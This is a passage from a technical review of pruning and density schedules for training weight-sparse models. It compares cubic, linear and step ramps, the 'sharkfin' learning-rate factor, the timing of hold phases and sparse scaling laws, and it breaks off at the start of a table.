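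The ImageNet result may partly reflect a weak baseline. In a separate comparison, Srinivas and colleagues used a different optimizer and learning rate, and a single 20-epoch cubic ramp brought ResNet-50 to 17.4% density with 74.65% accuracy. In the table, the cubic ramp had 60 epochs and an easier target of 20% density, but reached only 74.9%. The table's settings may therefore have suited one-step pruning better, since it had all 60 epochs to recover at the final density, but lowering density gradually still does not guarantee higher accuracy.

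### Three schedules at 1% density

The largest gap between the cubic and linear schedules comes from another experiment by Srinivas and colleagues, on ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10 at a target density of 1%. They trained in cycles of 20 epochs. The cubic and linear schedules lowered the density over the first 16 epochs of a cycle and held it for the last four. A third schedule, which they call a step, lowered the density all at once at epoch 10.

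| | Cubic | Linear | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs below 2% density in the first cycle | 7.5 | 4.2 | 10 |
| Accuracy after the first cycle | 62.7% | 47.6% | 39.9% |
| Accuracy after five cycles | 67.6% | 58.3% | 55.4% |

The first row follows from the formulas. The accuracies are averages with standard deviations of at most 1.2 points, so the differences are real for this network. After one pruning cycle, the cubic schedule leads the linear one by 15.1 points and the step schedule by 22.9. After five cycles, the leads shrink to 9.3 and 12.2 points, but the order stays the same.

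The step schedule had more than twice as much training below 2% density as the linear schedule but finished the first cycle nearly 8 points behind it. As with LLaMA-2-7B, a gradual descent helped even though it left less time at the target.

The order of the results is consistent with how much each schedule prunes at a time. The method prunes about once every 100 batches, or roughly 31 times in a 16-epoch ramp. The last pruning in the linear schedule cuts the density from about 4.2% to 1%, removing three-quarters of the remaining weights. No pruning in the cubic schedule removes more than about a fifth of the remaining weights.

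The learning rate may have made the end of the linear ramp more damaging. In their other CIFAR-10 runs, Srinivas and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold three-quarters of the way through a cycle. If they did the same here, the cubic schedule had practically reached its target by the time of the cut, while the linear one was still at 7.2% density. The linear schedule would then have had to remove 86% of the remaining weights while the updates were much smaller.

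### Letting the density rise again

Ordinary schedules only lower the density, but *Cyclical Pruning* raises it at the start of each cycle, to about 50% when the target is 1%, and then lowers it again. Weights removed in an earlier cycle restart from zero and have time to grow before the next severe cuts, so those that were pruned by mistake can recover.

Srinivas and colleagues tested whether this explains the improvement by comparing it with longer training alone. After one cubic cycle, they kept the mask fixed and trained for four more cycles with the same learning rates. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.1%, compared with 67.6% when each cycle also changed the mask. The overlap they report between the masks from the first and fifth cubic cycles implies that the first cycle had removed about 41% of the connections that survived the fifth.

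Cycles help mainly at low densities. With 100 epochs in each case, ResNet-56 reached 92.4% accuracy at 10% density both with and without cycles. At 1% density, five cycles of 20 epochs gave 71.0%, compared with 68.2% for a single long cubic ramp. In ResNet-50 at 5% density, three cycles reached 68.7% and beat both the single cubic ramp and one-step pruning.

This is relevant to weight-sparse transformers because the pruning step is nearly the same as the top-k magnitude projection, but changes the mask every hundred batches instead of every step. Removed weights can also return during an ordinary cubic ramp, but Srinivas and colleagues found that this almost never happened, which they attribute to the small learning rates of fine-tuning. A model trained from scratch uses larger learning rates for much of its training, so its weights may return more often. If they don't, a moving mask behaves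 much like a fixed one, and the shape of the density schedule matters more.

### Is it the shape or the time at low density?

A cubic ramp makes smaller relative cuts near the end than a linear ramp of the same length, and it reaches low densities sooner. Either difference could produce a better model.

In the OPT-125M experiment, both runs held the target density for 2,000 steps, but the cubic run spent more time near the target. With a target of 10%, the cubic run trained for about 2,960 steps below 20% density and the linear run for about 2,220, so the cubic run had a third more training within a factor of two of the target. With a target of 30%, it had 23% more. The extra time and the gap in loss both grow with sparsity, so the widening gap is consistent with both explanations.

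The one-step comparisons partly separate the effect of a sudden cut from the effect of time at the target density. The one-step schedule spends the most time at the target but still loses in LLaMA-2-7B and ResNet-20, so a sudden cut must do some harm that extra training does not repair, at least within these budgets. The linear schedule's abrupt ending plausibly does harm too, but these comparisons do not measure how much of the cubic schedule's lead comes from avoiding it.

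The fixed-mask experiment on ResNet-20 comes closer to measuring how much extra training time helps. Eighty more epochs at 1% density added only about one point, far less than the 15-point gap between the cubic and linear schedules. But the network in that test had followed a cubic ramp and had already mostly recovered, whereas the linear network had just lost three-quarters of its weights and then had four epochs to adjust. More training might have helped the linear network far more. A linear ramp followed by a longer hold phase would test this.

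There is a simple way to make the comparison fairer. On average over the ramp, a linear schedule is twice as far above the target density as a cubic one, so the total excess is the same when the ramp lengths satisfy

$$\tau_{\text{linear}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\tau_{\text{cubic}}$$

whatever the target. A linear ramp half as long as the cubic one, followed by a longer hold phase, therefore gives the same average density over the whole of training. For OPT-125M, the linear ramp would take 1,000 steps. It would then spend about 3,110 steps below 20% density, slightly more than the cubic run's 2,960. If the cubic schedule still won, extra time at low density could not be the reason. None of the four comparisons of cubic with linear adjusts the ramp in this way.

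Comparing linear with exponential schedules has the same problem in a stronger form. Azarian and Porikli pruned a trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 35 epochs. Their linear schedule reached its target only at the last step, so it had no hold phase, whereas the exponential ones removed most of the surplus weights early. Between epochs 15 and 20, the linear schedule and a relatively slow exponential were about one point ahead of the more aggressive exponentials, but they fell behind by the end. Azarian and Porikli report that removing weights at random came within 3.7 points of their magnitude pruning and would have beaten the linear version by 0.9, which suggests that the linear schedule finished about 4.6 points behind.

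The linear schedule's deficit more likely comes from the end of the run than from the early descent, when the cascade of shrinking weights made the run lose weights much faster than planned anyway. Accuracy started to fall at epoch 24 under every schedule except the most aggressive, just as the learning rate dropped to its lowest value. Azarian and Porikli conclude that the updates had become too small for the network to adapt to further pruning. A linear schedule has the most pruning left to do at that point, so part of its deficit comes from a mismatch with the learning rate.

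That objection is weaker for OPT-125M, where the learning rate was still at 56% of its peak when the ramp ended and half of training remained. The linear schedule did worse anyway, which is the best evidence that something other than a badly timed learning rate is involved. The gap of 0.08 in loss is much smaller than the gaps in the image classifiers.

### What carries over to a model trained from scratch

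None of the comparisons above tests the linear ramp in Gao and colleagues' setting, because they all start from a trained network. Pruning a trained network can remove much of what it has learned, but the sizes of its weights are already a rough guide to which ones it needs. A cubic schedule can therefore remove half of them quickly with reasonably good selection. In a network that starts from random values, pruning that fast early on means selecting weights before they have been trained much.

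The length of training differs as well. The pruned language models had a short period of extra training in which to recover, so any damage late in the ramp was likely to show in the final result. A transformer trained from scratch with Gao and colleagues' recipe spends half of its training at the target density, with a mask that can still change. They found that much faster annealing reached a similar test loss, which suggests that training at the target density may be enough to make up for a poorly shaped schedule. This evidence comes from their own models and doesn't compare cubic with linear schedules, but it is more relevant here than any of the compression results.

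The very low target is a reason to expect the opposite. In OPT-125M, the last of the 50 linear prunings took the density from 11.8% to 10%, removing 15% of the remaining weights. If the ending was to blame, that was enough to cause a measurable loss. A linear ramp to 0.1% ends far more steeply. Pruning after every step spreads the descent over many small cuts, but the model still has little time to adjust between them.

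The linear ramp is therefore the riskier default at 0.1%, though the penalty is unknown and could be close to zero after a long hold phase. A fair test within Gao and colleagues' recipe would compare a cubic ramp over the first half of training with a linear ramp over the first quarter, so that both models have the same average density during training. If the loss then differed consistently across several random seeds, the difference could be attributed to shape.

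## How must the learning rate change as density falls?

The learning rate sets how far each optimizer update moves the weights. In most training runs, it rises from zero during a short warmup, so that the first updates don't destabilize the model, and then decays towards zero. This schedule doesn't depend on density. Gao and colleagues found that sparser models need larger learning rates, so they raise the rate as the density falls. They report that gradually lowering the density brought no benefit without this change.

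### The sharkfin schedule

Gao and colleagues multiply an ordinary warmup-and-decay curve $w(t)$ by one over the square root of L0:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_0\, w(t)\, \frac{1}{\sqrt{L_0(t)}}$$

The constant $\eta_0$ is tuned separately for every experiment. The total number of weights stays the same throughout a run, so the extra factor relative to a dense model is $1/\sqrt{d(t)}$. For a ramp from full density to 0.1%, this factor grows from 1 to about 32.

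| Share of the ramp completed | Linear | Cubic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| 100% | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

The name "sharkfin" comes from the curve that results when this factor meets the ordinary decay. In the standard recipe, warmup takes the first 1% of training and the ramp ends at 50%. If the decay is a straight line to zero, the learning rate, as a multiple of the ordinary curve's peak, is:

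| Share of training completed | Ordinary curve | Sharkfin, linear ramp | Sharkfin, cubic ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 1.07 | 2.1 |
| 45% | 0.56 | 1.7 | 12.4 |
| 49.5% | 0.51 | 4.9 | 16.1 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

With a linear ramp, the factor and the decay nearly cancel for the first quarter of training, so the learning rate is almost flat. It then curves upwards, peaks when the density reaches its target, and falls linearly because L0 no longer changes. In a 20,000-step run, the rate more than triples in the last 100 steps of the ramp, which is also when the linear schedule prunes most harshly. The rate averages about 1.3 during the ramp and 8 during the hold phase.

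AdamW multiplies weight decay by the learning rate too, so the sharkfin also strengthens the pull of every weight towards zero.

### Annealing without the extra factor

Gao and colleagues tested the factor by training models of width 256, 512 and 1,024 at a range of learning rates, both with the sharkfin schedule and with an ordinary warmup and decay. The plotted cross-entropy losses run from about 1.2 to 1.35 across all widths and rates, so at a well-chosen rate the factor can lower the loss by at most about 0.15. Gao and colleagues conclude that the factor is necessary to get any benefit from annealing.

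Tuning the overall learning rate can't replace the factor, because tuning scales the whole curve by one number. At the end of the ramp, the ordinary curve is at half its early peak, while the sharkfin is at 16 times that peak. If the sharkfin gives the right rate at each density, an ordinary curve scaled to suit the final density is about 32 times too high at the dense start, and one scaled to suit the start is about 32 times too low at the end.

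A model trained at 0.1% density from the first step avoids this conflict because its factor never changes, so tuning $\eta_0$ accounts for it. An annealed model with an ordinary learning-rate curve is therefore at a disadvantage, which would explain why annealing looked useless without the sharkfin. This explanation is an inference, since the experiment measured only loss.

### Warmup and clipping

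Warmup still matters with the sharkfin. Gao and colleagues found it critical for stability at higher learning rates, and it substantially improved the best loss they could reach. Extending it from 1% of training to 5% or 10% gave a slight further improvement. A linear ramp is still at 80% density when a 10% warmup ends, so even that warmup finishes well before the model becomes very sparse.

Gradient clipping, the other safeguard in their recipe, is useful even with AdamW, which already divides each update by a running measure of gradient size. One very large gradient inflates that measure and distorts the updates that follow. Clipping limits the damage, and this probably matters more when the learning rate is 16 times its usual peak.

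### Why sparser networks may need larger steps

The clearest measurements come from Dey, Bergsma and Hestness (2024), *Sparse maximal update parameterization*. They trained GPT-like models with fixed random masks and tried a range of learning rates at each sparsity level. With standard settings, the best rate rose somewhat unpredictably as sparsity increased. The activations, the values passed between layers, also shrank as density fell.

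The reason they give concerns how much one update changes a layer's output. Each output of a layer with $n$ inputs and density $d$ sums about $dn$ terms. Adam moves each weight by roughly $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. If the resulting changes mostly push the output in the same direction, they add up in proportion to their number. If their signs are independent, they partly cancel and grow only with the square root:

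$$\text{aligned: } \Delta y \propto \eta\, d\, n \qquad\qquad \text{independent: } \Delta y \propto \eta\sqrt{d\,n}$$

Keeping $\Delta y$ constant as density falls requires a learning rate proportional to $1/d$ in the aligned case and $1/\sqrt{d}$ in the independent one. Dey and colleagues derive the aligned case and scale both the learning rate and the variance of the initial weights by $1/d$. The best learning rate then stayed near $2^{-6}$ at every sparsity level they tested. At 0.8% density, their method reached a loss 11.9% lower than standard settings and 1.9% lower than an existing method that corrects for width alone, so the density correction accounts for only the 1.9% gain.

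At 0.1% density, the $1/d$ rule would raise the learning rate 1,000-fold, while the sharkfin would raise it 32-fold. Gao and colleagues present their square root as an empirical choice, and the independent case is only one possible explanation. The $1/d$ derivation may not apply to their training, because their mask keeps the largest weights instead of a random set and their large $\epsilon$ makes update size depend on the gradient. It is unclear which power of density works best in their setup.

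Whether the mask is fixed or moving may matter less. In *Towards Structured Dynamic Sparse Pre-Training of BERT* (2021), a learning-rate sweep at 10% density confirmed that the best rates for fixed masks carry over to moving ones. BERT is an older language model that reads text in both directions.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, use the same $1/\sqrt{d}$ factor as Gao and colleagues. They train at constant density and regularly replace some connections with others. The table shows perplexity for a 350-million-parameter model, and "warmup" in it means a short warmup for each newly added connection.

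| Density | Neither change | Larger learning rate | Warmup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24.71 | 24.79 | 22.52 | 21.61 |
| 30% | 26.38 | 25.05 | 24.08 | 22.93 |
| 20% | 27.87 | 26.53 | 25.59 | 23.93 |
| 10% | 28.98 | 28.20 | 27.67 | 25.85 |

At 10% density, the larger rate lowers the loss by 0.03 on its own and by 0.07 when added to warmup. Density is constant within each run, so the factor raises the learning rate throughout training. The experiment therefore supports larger rates for sparse models but does not test whether the rate should rise as density falls during a run.

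New connections need a warmup there because they start with empty Adam averages. Late in training, the first update to such a weight has a size of about

$$\eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}$$

With the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first update to a weight with empty averages is 3.2 times the learning rate. Xiao and colleagues trace sudden jumps in loss to these oversized updates. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the averages for zeroed weights. Even with empty averages, their $\beta_2$ of 0.95 would give a first update of only 0.45 times the learning rate. This may be part of why their models tolerate such a steep rise in the learning rate.

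A moving mask may be another reason for larger steps. If the weights are normally distributed, the threshold that a zeroed weight must pass in one update to return rises about fivefold as density falls from 50% to 0.1%. Over the same stretch of a linear ramp, the sharkfin raises the learning rate 15-fold, while an ordinary curve lowers it by a third. Without the factor, the mask might barely change by the time the model reaches its target density, so it could not correct earlier mistakes. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it by counting how many weights return at each step with and without the factor.

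### Larger rates when pruning trained models

Jang and colleagues also needed larger learning rates at lower densities, although they pruned models that had already finished pretraining. They chose these peak rates for their gradual method:

| Model | 30% density | 10% density | 5% density | 1% density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
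| Qwen3-4B | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

As density falls from 30% to 1%, the chosen learning rate rises tenfold in three models and twofold in the fourth. The square-root rule predicts a 5.5-fold rise and the $1/d$ rule a 30-fold rise, so the choices are closer to the square-root rule. However, every chosen rate is one of only four values, which is too coarse to decide between the rules.

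A large learning rate from the first step made the loss spike, because it disturbed weights that were already close to a good solution. A short warmup prevented most of this damage. Jang and colleagues tried warmups lasting from 10% to 50% of training on OPT-125M. Every length was better than no warmup, but the longer ones did worse than the shortest, especially at low density.

They attribute this to the density already being low while the learning rate is still rising. With a target of 10%, the cubic ramp has reduced density to 56% by step 400, when the shortest warmup ends. With the longest warmup, the learning rate is only halfway to its peak at step 1,000, when density is already down to 21%, so the model has to recover from heavy pruning with small updates.

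The longest warmup and the sharkfin both peak at the end of the ramp. The warmup keeps the learning rate below its normal level until then, while the sharkfin starts at the normal level and rises.

Kurtic and Alistarh (2022) had the opposite problem in *GMP★*, where the learning rate fell too early. They pruned BERT while fine-tuning it on specific tasks. A single linear decay worked poorly because the rate was extremely small in the last few epochs, when the model was very sparse. They replaced it with a repeating two-epoch cycle in which the rate falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, allowing large updates late in the ramp. Unlike Jang and colleagues, they saw no benefit from warmup.

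The starting learning rate of each cycle mattered more at lower density. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, raising the rate from 0.00003 to 0.0001 improved accuracy from 76.3% to 79.3% at 3% density. At 10% density, accuracy rose from 80.8% at the lowest rate to a peak of 81.9% at 0.00008.

Kurtic and Alistarh also changed the density schedule. Their cubic ramp begins with a single cut to 30% density, which leaves more time to recover from the harder cuts later. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, this raised the score at 3% density from 77.2 to 79.1.

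With all the changes combined, magnitude pruning scored 81.3 on SQuAD at 3% density, compared with 59.6 for an earlier version trained for the same ten epochs. The gain can't be credited entirely to the learning rate, because the sparse model was also trained to imitate a dense one. Changing just one setting of that imitation training moved the score by 3.7 points.

### Reading comparisons that use one learning-rate curve

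An experiment that compares density schedules on a single learning-rate curve tests each schedule only with that curve. In the OPT-125M comparison, the cubic schedule beat the linear one. The cubic schedule had made half of its cuts by about step 413, when the learning rate was near its peak. The linear schedule reached the halfway point at step 1,000, when the rate had fallen to 83% of its peak, and made its last cuts at 56% of the peak. Some of the cubic schedule's lead may therefore come from making more of its cuts while the learning rate was high.

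Tying the learning rate to density, as the sharkfin does, creates a different problem, because switching from a linear to a cubic density ramp then changes the learning rate too. On the way to 0.1% density, the sharkfin's rate averages about 4.2 times the ordinary peak during a cubic ramp and 1.3 times during a linear one. A fairer experiment would train each density schedule with both learning-rate curves and tune $\eta_0$ separately for all four combinations. If the cubic schedule won with both curves, its advantage would be much harder to attribute to the learning rate.

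Negative results need particular caution. Annealing looked useless to Gao and colleagues under an ordinary learning-rate curve, and gradual magnitude pruning did poorly on BERT until Kurtic and Alistarh retuned it. *How to Prune Your Language Model* (2023) attributes the earlier BERT failures mainly to badly designed pruning and fine-tuning schedules. Ordinary decay lowers the learning rate late in training, which puts schedules that still have heavy pruning to do at a disadvantage, so comparisons on one such curve tend to favour schedules that reach low density early.

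## When in training should the final density be reached?

A training run has a fixed length, so a longer ramp leaves a shorter hold phase. During the ramp, training changes the sizes of the weights, and more time makes size a better guide to which weights the model needs. During the hold phase, the surviving weights train without the others, and more time lets the model recover from the cuts. If the dense phase, the ramp and the hold phase take shares $a$, $r$ and $h$ of the run, then

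$$a + r + h = 1$$

and the start and end of the ramp determine all three.

Ending the density ramp at the last step leaves the final set of weights no time to train together, which was one problem with Azarian and Porikli's linear schedule. But if the ramp ends almost immediately, the method has to choose which weights to keep while they are still close to their random starting values.

A model with a moving mask may need a shorter ramp, because the set of active weights can still change during the hold phase. But the best-documented ramp windows come from compression work with fixed masks.

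### The 50% and 80% settings

Gao and colleagues normally end their linear ramp at 50% of training. They also tried ending it at 20% and 80%, in models of width 256, 512 and 1,024, at a range of learning rates. They plotted only cross-entropy loss, so the sweep doesn't show how the end point affects circuit size. The loss axis runs from about 1.175 to 1.35 across all widths, learning rates and end points, so the end point can change the loss by at most about 0.2 in this sweep.

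For their largest, sparsest models, they found that extending the ramp to 80% of training helped. They report this in a footnote, without giving numbers or specifying whether the benefit was a lower loss or smaller circuits. The sweep can't test this finding, because even its widest model was half the usual width of 2,048.

The table shows how the end point of the density schedule affects a 20,000-step run with a target density of 0.1%. The learning rate is the sharkfin's peak as a multiple of the ordinary curve's peak, assuming linear decay to zero.

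| End of linear ramp | Steps in hold phase | Steps from 0.2% to 0.1% | Mean density over the run | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,000 | 4 | 10.1% | 26 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 10 | 25.1% | 16 |
| 80% | 4,000 | 16 | 40.1% | 6.4 |

Ending the ramp at 80% of training instead of 50% moves 6,000 steps from the hold phase to the ramp, but adds only six steps to the last halving of density. Nearly all the extra time is spent above 1% density. The last step of the ramp becomes somewhat gentler, removing about 6% of the remaining weights instead of 9%. The larger change is that the model has many more nonzero weights, on average, during training. If the 80% setting helps, that may be the main reason.

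Moving the end point also moves the sharkfin's peak, which changes the learning rate in the hold phase. If the ramp ends at a fraction $e$ of training, the learning rate summed over the hold phase is proportional to $(1-e)^2$, so it is 16 times as large when the ramp ends at 20% of training as when it ends at 80%. Tuning the overall learning rate only partly corrects for this, so the sweep varies the ramp and the learning-rate curve together.

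### A sweep of windows in language models

In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test of when to start and stop pruning. They trained language models from scratch on web text and pruned them during training to final densities of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. For the sweep, they used a model with 138 million prunable weights and trained it on either 33.5 or 67.1 billion tokens, both at least ten times the optimal amount for a dense model of that size and compute budget.

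Every 100 steps, they ranked all the prunable weights together and removed a fixed share of those that remained, so density fell exponentially during the ramp. Removed weights did not return, and the mask stayed fixed during the hold phase.

They gave the dense phase 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the compute and the ramp 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and left the rest for the hold phase. Ten of these combinations total no more than 100%. They ran each one at four densities and two training lengths, for 80 runs in total.

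Training densely for the first 25% of the compute and pruning over the next 50%, so that the model reached its final density at 75%, gave the lowest loss or came within 0.01 of it. When pruning took 50% of the compute, starting it at 25% beat starting it at 0% or 50% in seven of eight cases. When pruning started at 25%, the best length for it was 25% of the compute in the shorter training run, with a loss of 2.83, and 50% in the longer one, with a loss of 2.77. Pruning for longer did worse, particularly at 20% density.

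Jin and colleagues conclude that very sparse models need enough compute to recover after pruning, but their data show only that omitting the hold phase is harmful, not how short it can safely be. The two late schedules in this comparison start pruning 25% and 50% of the way through training and continue until the end, so neither spends any time training at a fixed final density.

### Shares of compute and shares of steps

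These percentages are shares of compute, not of training steps. Jin and colleagues count a step as cheaper when the model has fewer weights, so the same compute pays for more steps late in the run. For an exponential ramp to density $d^*$, the steps in each phase are in the ratio

$$\text{dense} : \text{ramp} : \text{hold} \;=\; 0.25 \;:\; \frac{0.5\,\ln(1/d^*)}{1-d^*} \;:\; \frac{0.25}{d^*}$$

The table converts their best window into shares of training steps. The last row applies the same rule to a density far below any they tested.

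| Final density | Ramp starts | Ramp ends | Hold phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 72% | 28% |
| 60% | 19% | 68% | 32% |
| 40% | 15% | 62% | 38% |
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 98.5% |

This reading fits their report that a model pruned to 20% density has, on average over training, about 40% of its original weights. The conversion also gives 40%, whereas a window of 25% to 75% of the steps would give 55%.

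At 20% density, their best window therefore ends about halfway through the steps, as Gao and colleagues' standard ramp does. At 0.1%, the same shares of compute would put nearly all the steps in the hold phase, because each step there takes so little compute. So at an extreme target, "prune from 25% to 75%" describes very different schedules depending on whether the percentages refer to compute or steps.

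### Loss and the average number of weights

Jin and colleagues also looked for a formula that would predict the loss of a pruned model. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates the loss of a dense language model to its size and its amount of training data, and replaced the size with the average number of weights during training, $\bar N$:

$$L = \frac{A}{\bar N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

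Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the loss that no amount of data or weights can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results.

The derivation assumes that, at a constant number of weights, loss falls as a power of the compute $C$ used so far, and that the compute for a step is proportional to the number of weights left. The drop in loss during stage $k$ of the pruning is then roughly

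$$\Delta L_k \propto C_{k-1}^{-\gamma-1}\, N_k$$

where $N_k$ is the number of weights in that stage and $\gamma$ is the exponent of the power law. Jin and colleagues found that the factor containing $C$ barely changed after about 100 prunings. If it is constant, the total drop depends only on the sum of the $N_k$, and therefore on their average. The derivation leaves out the jump in loss when weights disappear, because the jumps had little effect on the final loss in their runs.

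Jin and colleagues fitted the formula to 30 models of three sizes, with densities from 20% to 100%. Its predictions were off by 0.016 on average, and the largest error was 0.03, at 40% density. Separately, they pruned a model of 1.14 billion weights to 50% density and trained a dense model with the same average size and compute. The final scores were 2.44 and 2.46. The paper labels these scores as perplexities, but they look more like losses. The dense model ended with 1.34 times as many weights as the pruned one.

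In one worked use of the law, they plan a model that should reach a loss of 1.89 and then process 100 trillion tokens for its users. The plan is to train on 16.6 trillion tokens with an average of 28 billion weights and finish at 20% density with 14 billion. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and use takes about two:

$$6 \times 28\times10^{9} \times 16.6\times10^{12} \;+\; 2 \times 14\times10^{9} \times 100\times10^{12} \;\approx\; 5.6\times10^{24}$$

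The best dense plan has 23.5 billion weights, trains on 24.4 trillion tokens and needs $8.14\times10^{24}$ operations, so the sparse plan needs 31% fewer. The sparse plan works because the loss depends on the model's average size during training, while the compute needed to use the model depends on its final size.

The law can't determine when to prune. With the number of tokens fixed, later pruning always raises $\bar N$, so the predicted loss keeps falling as the ramp moves later. Taken literally, the law predicts that a model that stays dense until the last step and then loses 99.9% of its weights would match a dense model. Jin and colleagues fitted the law only to schedules they had already tuned, all of which left time for recovery.

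### The same window, measured in steps

In *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023), Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues also pruned between 25% and 75% of the way through training, but in steps and with a cubic ramp. They wanted to start with a reasonably well-trained model and leave enough time to train the final set of weights. Two of them, Utku Evci and Dan Alistarh, later worked with Jin, so the two papers' choices of start and end points are not fully independent.

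They tested the window on ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, at 6.25% density. Each run used 900 million images.

| Ramp starts | Ramp ends | Ramp length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 62.5% | 50% | 45.13% |
| 25% | 75% | 50% | 45.28% |
| 37.5% | 87.5% | 50% | 45.04% |
| 12.5% | 87.5% | 75% | 45.33% |
| 47.5% | 62.5% | 15% | 44.65% |

Moving a 50% ramp earlier or later changed accuracy by at most 0.24 points, about as much as changing how often pruning happened, which changed it by up to 0.2 points. Only the 15% ramp was clearly worse. Its accuracy was 0.48 points lower than that of the ramp in the table's first row, even though both ramps ended at the same point and had equally long hold phases. At this density, a ramp can therefore be too short even when the model has more than a third of training left to recover. A hold phase of 12.5% was long enough, at least after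 a ramp that took three-quarters of the run.

Frantar and colleagues fitted their own scaling law, which uses the final number of nonzero weights $N$ and the final density $d$ instead of an average:

$$L = \left(a_S\,d^{\,b_S} + c_S\right) N^{-b_N} + \left(\frac{a_D}{D}\right)^{b_D} + c$$

At a given $N$, lowering the density improves the loss, because the model starts larger and has more weights to choose from. The benefit levels off as $d^{\,b_S}$ approaches zero. To match a sparse model trained on the same data, a dense model needs this many times as many weights as the sparse model has nonzero ones:

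$$\left(\frac{a_S\,d^{\,b_S} + c_S}{a_S + c_S}\right)^{-1/b_N}$$

Under Jin and colleagues' law, this multiple is instead the average number of weights divided by the final number. The table compares the two laws' values for the cubic ramp that runs from 25% to 75% of the training steps, using the constants that Frantar and colleagues fitted to T5, a language model. The last row is far outside the range of the data used to fit either law.

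| Final density | Average-size law | Final-density law |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 12.5% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 376 | 3.6 |

The laws nearly agree at 25% density but differ a hundredfold at 0.1%. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of equally capable dense ones, which allows a rough check. Ordinary hardware also multiplies by the zeros, so a model at 0.1% density does about 1,000 times the work that its nonzero weights require. The other law's multiple of 3.6 then means about 280 times the compute of an equally good dense model, which is within their range. The average-size law's multiple of 376 means less than three times the compute, far below that range. The average-size law probably fails at extreme sparsity, so it is a poor argument for a long ramp there.

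Even the final-density law may be optimistic. Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results at around 1.6% density, where their formula predicts a small improvement. They suspect that imperfect pruning and optimization are the cause.

### A hold phase at mild sparsity

A hold phase has little to repair when pruning does little damage. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* tests this on ResNet-18 at 27.1% density. With a linear ramp over the whole run, the network reached 95.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 95.19% with an added hold phase, 95.30% with a dense phase before the ramp, and 95.17% with both.

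These differences are hard to distinguish from noise. Repeating the pruning at this density with five random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.09 points. The dense network scored 95.27%, so even without a hold phase the pruned network lost only about 0.2 points.

The damage grows at lower densities. Without a hold phase, accuracy was 95.06% at 10% density and 93.86% at 5%. For two other image classifiers at 2% to 3% density, the researchers included long hold phases, 200 of 350 epochs in one case and 100 of 400 in the other. They consider a hold phase particularly important at extreme sparsity, but they did not train those two networks without one, so the size of its benefit there is unknown.

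### From 90% to 99.9% sparsity

Some interpretability models have densities within the range that compression researchers have tested. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict steps in formal mathematical proofs, at densities from 10% to 75%. The windows from compression research are a reasonable starting point for such models. It is much less clear that they are a reasonable starting point for a model at 0.1% density.

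The main reason to expect the windows to carry over is that the exact end point mattered little. Jin and colleagues found one window that was at or near the best at every density from 80% to 20%, and Frantar and colleagues found almost no difference between several windows at 6.25%. The extremes are also worth avoiding at any density, because a model always needs some training before the selection and some after it. Gao and colleagues' ramp ends in the middle of the run, well inside the range that worked elsewhere.

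But a ramp to 0.1% has to cut density much further. Density halves 2.3 times to reach 20%, four times to reach 6.25% and ten times to reach 0.1%. The 15% ramp that did poorly in the image transformer still spent about 6% of training on the last halving, while Gao and colleagues' standard linear ramp spends only 0.05%. If time near the target matters in the same way at 0.1%, their ramp is much too abrupt.

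Their models train successfully anyway, which suggests that something in the method makes up for it, perhaps the moving mask or the sharkfin. The compression studies used neither. Jin and colleagues found that the best learning rate for a dense model was also at or near the best for a sparse one, but their lowest density was 20%. At that density the sharkfin would raise the rate only 2.2-fold, which is less than the fourfold spacing between the rates they tried. At 0.1% density it would raise the rate 32-fold.

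Gao and colleagues shortened the hold phase to 20% of training for their sparsest models. Jin and colleagues' results suggest preserving the hold phase as models get sparser, but they showed only that having none is harmful, so the two studies are compatible. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models were also their largest, so they may have needed the longer ramp because of their size.

For a model at 0.1% density, ending the ramp at 50% of the steps is a sensible default, but the best support for it is Gao and colleagues' loss sweep. The compression windows add little beyond evidence against very short ramps and missing hold phases, and a moving mask may make even very short ramps tolerable. Changing the curve would affect the last halving of density, from 0.2% to 0.1%, far more than moving the end point. In a 20,000-step run, a cubic ramp that ends at 50% spends 1,000 steps on that halving and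 keeps the 10,000-step hold phase, while a linear ramp that ends at 80% spends only 16 steps on it.

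## Is a dense phase needed, or can a model be sparse from initialization?

A model can be sparse from its first training step, which would make the ramp unnecessary. Large language models trained this way can come close to dense ones at densities of 10% and above. The direct evidence at 0.1% comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that a long ramp helps but a ramp of only a few steps reaches a similar loss.

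Training can start in four ways:

| Start | Weights at the first step | Mask |
|---|---|---|
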